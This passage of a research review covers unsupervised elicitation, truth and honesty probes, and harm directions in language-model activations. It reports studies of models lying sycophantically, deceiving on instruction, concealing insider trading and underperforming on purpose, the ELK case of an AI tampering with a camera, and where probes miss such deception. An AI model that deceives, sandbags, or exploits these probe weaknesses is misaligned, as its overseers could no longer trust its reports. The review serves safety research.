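For Alpaca, the human label for each pair came from one annotator, and the test counted the majority view of four people as correct. On a different task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM scored about 80% and five human annotators scored 60%.

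Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The random errors did more harm, which is the opposite of what usually happens with weak labels. They attribute this to ICM's labels being closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model would have made many of ICM's mistakes anyway, and training on them reduces its accuracy only slightly but does not correct them.

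In its largest test, "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", then trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built from those labels. On average, this version scored as well as one trained using Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both versions, so the comparison measures how well each met that model's standard.

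ICM fails when the intended concept is not salient to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A pretrained model's concept of a good poem doesn't include mentioning the sun, so more unlabeled poems would not help.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and measures the complexity of a set of answers by the probability the model assigns to the whole set. A set with a probability of 1 in 8 takes 3 bits to describe, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Maximising coherence means choosing the set with the shortest description. On this account, the method is only as good as the prior, and a model of human text may well need fewer bits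 to describe a popular misconception than the truth.

### What replication left standing

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026), which shares an author with the ICM paper, tested which parts of ICM matter. It found that much simpler techniques, such as feeding the model's own answers back to it as examples, did nearly as well. Without any true labels, these techniques closed 83% to 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of what correct examples achieved. Alpaca results are therefore weak evidence of whether ICM's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness are good, because even a random label was enough to show the model what the task was.

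Shrivastava and colleagues used the original code and settings but could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without true labels could not have known when to stop.

They also found that true labels could leak into the TruthfulQA result, so some of ICM's 90.9% may come from this leak. The benchmark has several candidate answers to each question, and the rule for contradictions grouped these answers by their true label. If four answers share a label and one is blatantly false, the rule forces ICM to label the other three false too, however plausible they seem.

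The size of the training set mattered too. With about 2,000 examples, the simple methods almost matched training on true labels. With about 30,000, training on true labels gained about 10 more points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger training sets teach the model something new, whereas the unsupervised methods only draw out what it already has.

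That may be enough for common moral judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, and its labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models tested. On the ETHICS dataset, accuracy for the smaller Llama model rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are. ETHICS annotators came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset's makers discarded cases on which the annotators disagreed. A high score on ETHICS therefore means agreement with judgements already widespread, at least among people like the annotators.

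Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced errors to 4.1%, from 12.0% for the pretrained models, on statements about human rights, such as whether a given group should have the right to defend itself in court. This test suits ICM unusually well because the benchmark counts "true" as the right answer for every group, and giving everything the same label is a degenerate solution that scores well on mutual predictability.

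### When politics is more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets containing other features that a learner could find instead of truth. They tested CCS and related probes, along with the bootstrapping method that had nearly matched ICM. In one experiment, the methods had to identify which of two maths solutions was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

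Another dataset contained statements by politicians and others, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Every method found political leaning when the prompt specified it. When the prompt specified correctness instead, the labels from nearly all the methods still matched political leaning better. The exceptions were a group of methods that combined many directions, but even these did not help reliably. On a set of news comments, where the prompt specified sexual explicitness, nearly every method's labels followed toxicity about as closely or more closely.

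The unsupervised methods also did poorly when malicious sequences of computer commands made up only 1% of the training examples or were absent, and the rest were safe. They scored at most 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

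Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths problems with political claims that have no factual answer. The methods were about as confident on those claims as on the maths. In a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they report that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. For values, this may be the most worrying result, because the labels were confident and coherent but there was no truth for them to match. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training or fine-tuning, so weak labels might have steered the learner away from some of these distractors.

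### What the model knows and what a person would say

Weak labels from people bring back a competing concept, what people believe, which is probably very salient. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. A thief, or the system itself, might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there after it has gone. To predict such a video correctly, the system must in some way represent the tampering. The problem is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from what the system represents.

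People can label cases simple enough for them to understand, and two kinds of reporter fit those labels. The direct translator converts the system's picture of the world into human terms, and the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If the labels contain no mistakes, both have the same training loss. If the labels do contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

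Unlabeled cases could steer the learner away from the simulator only if the simulator did worse on some consistency condition. It does not do worse on negation consistency, because someone fooled by the camera will say that the diamond is there and deny that it is gone. Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency conditions to fail in the same way, because representations of other people's beliefs, which help a model predict text, would satisfy them too.

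The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another label-free condition, rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the system's internal state changes. A simulator that looks only at the video should do badly on this. But it could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary a lot without being more honest.

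Consistency helps when people contradict themselves. If they label two wordings of a claim differently, a learner that treats the wordings alike has to override one of the labels, as in the expansion theorems. But if a rater's mistake is stable and predictable, unlabeled data makes the mistake easier to learn, because it shows the learner which other cases resemble the ones the rater got wrong.

Unlabeled data can still show that there is more than one concept to choose from. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with companies, the activations formed four groups, one for each combination of topic and Alice's opinion. Someone who saw those groups would know that there were two distinctions, and a correct label on a case where they disagree would show which one is intended. In the diamond example, such a case would be tampering that fools people who watch the video but that someone can confirm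 in another way.

### Whether enough labels always lead to imitation

In November 2025, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that weak-to-strong generalization should disappear in the limit. As the learner gets stronger and receives more weak labels, it will at some point be able to model its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors, and doing so will then fit the labels best.

Demski notes that the learner may have to be much stronger than the supervisor before this happens. Suppose the supervisor gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If it generates labels one flip at a time, they will look like a random mixture of heads and tails. A learner with only those two hypotheses cannot model the mixture. It also needs the hypothesis that the coin is fair, which the supervisor never had. He compares this to emulating an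 old games console, which takes a far more powerful computer than the console itself.

The experiments fit this argument better than their headline gains suggest, because OpenAI's learners often lost accuracy late in training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simplified image network and finds the same pattern when data are abundant. The learner corrects its labels early on, but overtraining can then undo some of the benefit. In theoretical work, regularisation and early stopping explain some of the gains, and they also work by limiting how much the learner takes from its supervisor.

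On OpenAI's language datasets, though not in chess, larger learners recovered more of the gap, which is evidence against the argument, at least over the range tested. The argument also doesn't apply to errors that depend on something the learner never sees, such as the time of day when a rater scored an answer. But a language model can learn people's stable misconceptions from text, so the limit may be much closer with human supervisors than it was with small language models.

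Demski proposes treating a weak label as limited evidence that shifts the odds, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating takes each label as certain. A label might double the odds from 2 to 1 (67%) to 4 to 1 (80%). This alone only delays imitation. If the learner starts out favouring the truth over "what my supervisor would say" by 1,000 to 1, ten labels that each double the odds the other way will reverse its preference. Demski therefore also proposes limiting the supervisor's total influence by making each new label count for less. If the first label doubles the odds and each later one carries half as much evidence as the one before, together they can shift the odds by a factor of at most 4. The truth then stays ahead by at least 250 to 1, however many labels arrive.

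Demski says that the formal details are incomplete and that the idea offers no extra hope of superhuman performance. The limit also applies to correct labels. If the wanted concept starts at odds of 100 to 1 against, as a liking for poems about the sun might, a factor of 4 only improves the odds to 25 to 1 against. A tight limit keeps wrong labels from displacing the wanted concept if it is already salient. Loosening the limit lets people teach the learner something new, but also lets it learn their mistakes. Choosing a limit requires an estimate of the supervisor's reliability, which the supervisor's own labels cannot provide.

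## Honesty: do models represent truth as one thing?

Limiting a supervisor's influence protects truth only if the learner already represents truth prominently. If one direction in the learner's representation separated all true statements from all false ones, labels on easy statements would be enough to find it, and that direction would also separate true from false among statements that nobody can check. If the learner instead uses a different direction for each kind of truth, labels can identify only the directions for the kinds they cover.

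### A direction for true statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded a language model's activations on short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Their datasets also included negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and". For the simplest datasets, they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation. True and false statements fell into largely separate groups, even though this method uses no labels.

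They then used labels to find a direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. This direction also separated true statements from false ones on other topics and in other sentence structures. Shifting a false statement's activations along it made the model treat the statement as true, and the opposite shift made the model treat true statements as false. The direction therefore affected the model's output as well as correlating with truth.

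### Why negation reversed some probes

Other researchers soon found that probes trained on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

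$$\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

where **μ** is an average, **t**<sub>G</sub> is a general truth direction and **t**<sub>P</sub> is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum **t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>. Among negated statements, truth varies along **t**<sub>G</sub> − **t**<sub>P</sub> instead. If the two directions are perpendicular, how well the probe separates negated statements depends on |**t**<sub>G</sub>|² − |**t**<sub>P</sub>|². The probe works if the general direction is stronger, does no better than chance if they are equal, and gets the answers backwards if the other is stronger.

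Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three situations in a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model processes text in 32 layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer before. They trained probes at every layer and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is an exactly backwards ranking.

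At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probes worked on both kinds of statement. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's processing.

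Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, linked probes' success on negated statements to the model's capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as success. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so its two failures may reflect the choice of layer more than the model's ability.

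Bao and colleagues also ran a control on a version of the 8-billion-parameter model with random weights. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned. Bao and colleagues caution that this may be the overlap between truth and what people widely believe.

### One direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued against a universal truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and maths, and trained a probe on each dataset to tell right answers from wrong ones. Probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.

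"Orthogonal" overstates the geometric result. Azizian and colleagues count two directions as nearly orthogonal if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which is an angle of more than 60 degrees. The model in their main experiments has 3,584 activations per layer, so two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Two probes with a similarity of 0.4 would count as nearly orthogonal despite being far more alike than random directions.

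Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, about what follows from what
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
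- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information", where "true" means that people generally regard the behaviour as ethical

A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. The probes transferred to ethics, where the model could not know whether a statement like "I told the jury the correct information" was true. The shared direction might therefore represent something broader than truth, such as what people would endorse.

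To find the dataset-specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this several times. They then removed directions that only some of the datasets shared. Probes trained on what remained were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. A probe trained on a single dataset can mix general and dataset-specific directions, so poor transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

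Ying and colleagues also questioned the use of ordinary cosine similarity. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, which have little effect on a probe's scores. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

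Here *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations. Suppose there are two activations, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The weighted similarity is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.92, so the probes rank inputs very similarly, even though the ordinary cosine similarity of their weights is −0.6.

The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is partly expected, because the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The result still shows that low cosine similarity is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

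Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested whether training on several datasets produces a probe that works on a new one. They began with probes trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They then trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on one they had left out. The table gives average AUROCs on three other datasets, covering science, common sense and fact-checking:

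| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

These results are much better than those of Azizian and colleagues, who also trained on several datasets and tested on another. One likely reason is that Cho and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers to read, while Azizian and colleagues judged answers that the models had produced themselves. A model's own wrong answer is often its best guess, so its activations may contain nothing that marks it as wrong. Azizian and colleagues also probed later layers.

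Even where a general truth direction exists, the model may not use it. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along general and specific truth directions while it processed factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which a probe can detect but the model doesn't use as a single direction. If so, weak labels on some kinds of statement would not determine how a learner treats other kinds.

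### Do activations reveal more than answers?

A truth direction would be most valuable if it revealed something that the model's answers did not. Cho and colleagues compared probes with simply asking the model how likely an answer is to be true. For Qwen2-7B, asking gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets, and a method based on activations gave 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, however, asking scored only 0.48, while the activation-based method scored 0.93.

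This exception matters because shared misconceptions are the errors a human supervisor would pass on. But the TruthfulQA probes were trained on labelled misconceptions and transferred poorly to other facts. They may have learned to recognise what a misconception looks like, which would not help detect one that nobody had labelled.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a direction to choose among answers improved accuracy when the answers were supplied with the questions, but not when a model wrote them. A direction found from 50 labelled TruthfulQA questions gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 80.4% on other questions, compared with 28.7% for choosing the answer whose words the model gave the highest probability. In another test, a model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and a direction found from science questions was used to choose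 among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer, although a perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. The paper attributes this failure to format, because the direction came from short, ready-made answers.

Activations may also add little to an error detector that already uses the model's output. When *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to such a detector, AUROC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where the detector was already close to perfect, AUROC rose by less than 0.005.

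*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers. To rule out such clues, it also tested a model on claims about where an ant ended up after a described series of moves on a grid. Nothing in the claims themselves showed whether they were true. For short paths, the probe's AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own judgement. For paths too long for the model to follow, it was 0.58, compared with 0.54. So activations can contain information that the model's answer doesn't, but in this test they did so mainly when the model could partly work out where the ant ended up.

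### When the model says what it does not believe

All of these probes separate true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones. An honesty probe would instead have to detect when a model says something it does not believe. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, Long and colleagues (2025) found that when a model is told to deceive, probes track the answer it has been told to give, not the facts. If an assistant is told to call a poisonous mushroom safe, such a probe could classify "it is safe" as true.

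Ying and colleagues tested a form of dishonesty that occurs without such an instruction. They asked a model science and maths questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as sycophantic lying. The controls had the same question and user biography, but the user favoured a different answer and the model kept its original one. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this test, and probes from earlier work also failed. The probes did better on most of the existing deception tests, in which models conceal insider trading, deliberately underperform or lie while playing a role.

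In a further test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies here, because the user expects false ones. The probes again scored about 0.55, but this result is harder to interpret and therefore less informative than the failure on sycophancy. A probe that perfectly detected literal truth would score 0 under this labelling, and if honesty means saying what one believes, a true statement here could even count as honest.

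A probe trained on all the datasets together, including both of these tests, did well on every one. But it needed examples of each kind of dishonesty, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss new kinds. Training a model as an assistant seems to make probes generalize less well to kinds of dishonesty they weren't trained on. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before that training and 0.62 after it.

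Honesty has one advantage over truth as a target for weak supervision. Ying and colleagues labelled sycophancy by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure, so nobody had to know which answer was correct. The same comparison could work on questions beyond a supervisor's knowledge. But these labels can also be systematically wrong. A mathematician's opinion is evidence about a maths question, so a model that changes its answer after hearing it may have changed its best guess.

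### Is there a gap in the unlabeled activations?

Under the cluster assumption, a learner can correct its supervisor only if it can find a gap between true and false statements without labels. Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that such a gap exists for simple statements, but their datasets varied in little besides truth. Azizian and colleagues used more varied data. When they plotted activations from their seven datasets without using the labels, most of the datasets formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was less prominent.

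Cho and colleagues measured this more directly in 11 models. Probes trained on TruthfulQA labels had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, while features computed without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.62. Right and wrong answers each formed a single group, and the two groups differed mainly in their averages. Assigning each answer to the group with the nearer average worked about as well as a trained probe.

Two groups with different averages can still merge into a single hump, like the two bell curves discussed earlier. If a probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, then

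$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a dip appears between the centres only if *d* is above 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. Six of the 11 models were at or below that level. For the best one, at 0.97, the density halfway between the centres would be about a fifth lower than at the centres themselves.

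The AUROCs are measured, but the size of the dip is inferred and depends on the assumed bell curves. Even if the dip is real, it lies along one direction among thousands, and Cho and colleagues needed labels to find that direction. A few labels may be enough, since 25 gave 90% of the full performance on GPT-2, but those labels were correct.

Logical consistency was more useful than density for some models. On the same questions, contrast-consistent search reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85 on two 7-billion-parameter models, but it was close to chance on the smallest GPT-2.

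### Do labels on easy statements reach hard ones?

People make most of their labelling errors on hard cases, so it matters whether a direction learned from easy statements also works on hard ones. Poulis and colleagues tested this by varying how many steps it takes to check a statement. An easy example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder version lists five cities and requires counting, but the facts involved are equally simple.

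A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the harder statements, but the probe trained on labels for the easier ones did not find it. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and probes trained on sums with two had AUROCs below 0.65 on sums with three.

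Asking the model whether each statement was correct changed the directions considerably. For simple facts, the probe trained with the question was almost perpendicular to the one trained without it. The question helped arithmetic probes transfer to simple facts but did not make probes transfer to the harder tasks.

Hard knowledge seems to be less of an obstacle than long calculations. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple facts and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions that includes expert subjects, where they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. They also used one of the probes to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. Their figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

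The failure on multi-step statements was measured only in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer. Larger models may do better, as they did on negation. If the pattern holds, it would be a problem for the work people most need help supervising, such as finding a flaw in a million lines of code, which is more like doing a long calculation than recalling an obscure fact. All of these probes also had correct labels for the easy cases, which a weak supervisor might not provide.

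### Does the intention to deceive cause the text?

Unlabeled data is more likely to help when the label describes a cause of the input. An intention to deceive is such a cause, and it should leave traces in both the text and the activations that produce the text. The truth of a statement, however, depends on what the statement means and what the world is like, and the model producing it may have no information about whether it is true.

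*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between refusing to answer and making something up. The model's computation determines which it does, so its activations must contain information about that choice, though not necessarily about whether an answer is correct. In the experiments, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the question, which was within the noise.

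Applying this argument to honesty is an inference, because choosing to refuse is different from choosing to deceive. None of these studies measured whether unlabeled data helps a learner more with honesty than with truth. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on examples of sycophancy detected it almost perfectly, but probes trained on factual truth missed it, so sycophancy and other forms of deception may have separate causes in the model. Unlabeled data might then reveal several groups of dishonest answers, and a learner would need at least one reliable label for each.

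Even a perfect detector of deceptive intent would miss sincere mistakes, such as a misconception that the model has learned from human text.

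## Harmfulness: a recoverable direction and its limits

A learner might recognise harm more easily than dishonesty. Honesty depends on what an assistant believes, but most of the evidence that a request is harmful is in the request itself, as when someone asks for help with poisoning a person. Even small language models contain a direction that separates openly harmful requests from ordinary ones. Requests near the boundary are harder to classify, and a supervisor is also most likely to get these wrong.

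### A direction found in twelve models

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for such a direction in twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families: Llama, Google's Gemma and two generations of Qwen. Each family supplied a base model, a version trained as an assistant and a version that no longer refuses requests. Llorente-Saguer trained each direction on 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 everyday ones from Alpaca.

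All the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before recording any activations.

The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations for everyday prompts from the average for harmful ones. A second method starts from the result and adjusts the direction **w** to increase

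$$\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j}\sigma\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j)\big)$$

Here **x**<sub>*i*</sub> and **x**<sub>*j*</sub> are the activations for a harmful and an everyday prompt, *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of each, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is a smooth version of AUROC, since each pair adds more when the harmful prompt has the higher score.

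On new prompts, the second method had an average AUROC of 0.982 and simple subtraction 0.975. Base models did about as well as assistants, so pretraining alone seems to produce the direction. Llorente-Saguer also tested it on two other collections of harmful prompts, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful:

| Harmful prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
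| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The AUROCs are higher for XSTest even though it should be the harder comparison, so something other than harm may make its prompts easy to tell apart from HarmBench's. On the Qwen3.5 assistant, Llorente-Saguer also tried a score that used no harmful examples, only the angle between a prompt's activations and the average for Alpaca prompts. It separated HarmBench from XSTest with an AUROC of 0.957, but HarmBench from Alpaca with only 0.690. The high figures for XSTest are therefore weak evidence that the direction tracks harm rather than some difference in style.

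A direction with a high AUROC can also make many errors in practice. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the direction detected 80% of harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a million requests would produce about 800 correct detections and 10,000 false alarms.

### What an angle of 82 degrees means

Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between the harm direction and the direction along which harmless prompts vary most. It averaged 81.7 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.14. This is weak evidence that the model separates harm from the ordinary differences between prompts, because with about 900 to 2,000 activations per layer, even a random direction was 88.1 degrees from the harm direction, a cosine similarity of 0.03. The harm direction overlaps slightly more with the main direction of harmless variation than chance would produce, though still very little.

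Because the overlap is small, a learner without labels can infer little about harm from the most prominent difference between harmless prompts. As a harm detector, this main axis had an average AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.64 for random directions. Both figures depend on labels to decide which end of the direction means "harmful".

Adding harmful prompts to the unlabeled data would help only if there were enough of them. If a share *p* of prompts is harmful and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are a distance Δ apart, that difference contributes *p*(1 − *p*)Δ² to the variance. This is 0.25Δ² when half the prompts are harmful but only about 0.01Δ² when 1% are, so in realistic traffic other differences between prompts could easily hide it.

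The direction also depends on how researchers read the activations. Llorente-Saguer's main method takes the highest value of each activation across all the words of a prompt. Another common method uses only the activations at the end of the prompt, after the markers that cue an assistant to reply. On the four assistants, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and removing the second direction from the activations hardly affected detection by the first method. Both methods had AUROCs of about 0.99, so two quite different directions can fit the same labels almost equally well.

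### Recognising harm and refusing to answer

The difference may arise partly because an assistant's refusal forms at the end of the prompt. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, cite Arditi and colleagues (2024) for the finding that refusal depends on a single direction and Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) for the finding that it depends on several. Assistants usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so on ordinary examples a refusal direction looks like a harm direction.

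To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that an assistant had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last word of the request, the activations for these mistakes were closer to those for other requests with the same harmfulness, but at the end of the whole prompt they were closer to those for requests that had received the same type of response (an answer or a refusal).

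Zhao and colleagues then asked the assistants whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". This shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the assistants' judgement of harm unchanged, because many refusals also begin with "No".

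The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters for weak supervision if an older assistant's refusals serve as labels. A learner that represents refusal as clearly as harmfulness can then learn to predict whether the older assistant would refuse a request rather than whether the request is harmful, much as a learner can predict what a person would say rather than what is true.

### How self-harm directions change between layers

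Llorente-Saguer's prompts covered many kinds of harm. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) studied only self-harm, using social media posts and four assistants with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97 on a dataset with clear examples and 0.70 to 0.82 on X-Sensitive, which contains more figurative language. The probes missed posts that described self-harm in metaphors and wrongly flagged mental health campaigns and descriptions of other people's crises.

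These probes worked best in the last or second-last layer. The self-harm direction changed gradually from layer to layer, with cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but the average similarity between the first and last thirds of the network was only 0.14 to 0.38. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros call these directions nearly orthogonal and conclude that an early direction does not transfer to late layers. As with the truth directions, low cosine similarity is weak evidence of poor transfer, but the direction clearly rotates, so the layers do not all share a single self-harm vector.

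### Probes that learned the form of a request

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much worse transfer than Llorente-Saguer did. They trained probes on seven assistants with up to 72 billion parameters, taking harmful questions from one of two datasets and harmless examples from Alpaca. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. No probe classified more than 31% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench correctly, and one got every prompt wrong.

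To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on how harmful prompts were phrased. They also relied on vocabulary, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest as harmful.

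The two studies used different metrics and different kinds of training data. A high AUROC only requires harmful prompts to score higher than harmless ones, whereas high accuracy also requires the threshold from the old data to suit the new data. Wang and colleagues' harmful examples were largely questions, while Alpaca, their harmless set, consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could do well by telling questions from instructions. Such a probe would misclassify HarmBench's harmful instructions. Llorente-Saguer used instructions for both classes and removed one obvious clue, the full stop, but others may have remained.

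If harmful requests in the unlabeled data also share a distinctive form, a learner can learn to detect that form instead of the harm, as the unsupervised probes did with "Banana" and "Shed".

### One group of harmful requests or many

For a learner that votes within clusters, it matters whether harmful requests form one dense group or several. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hatred. In all but one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' weights. If all 55 probes were equally long and equally similar, any two would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

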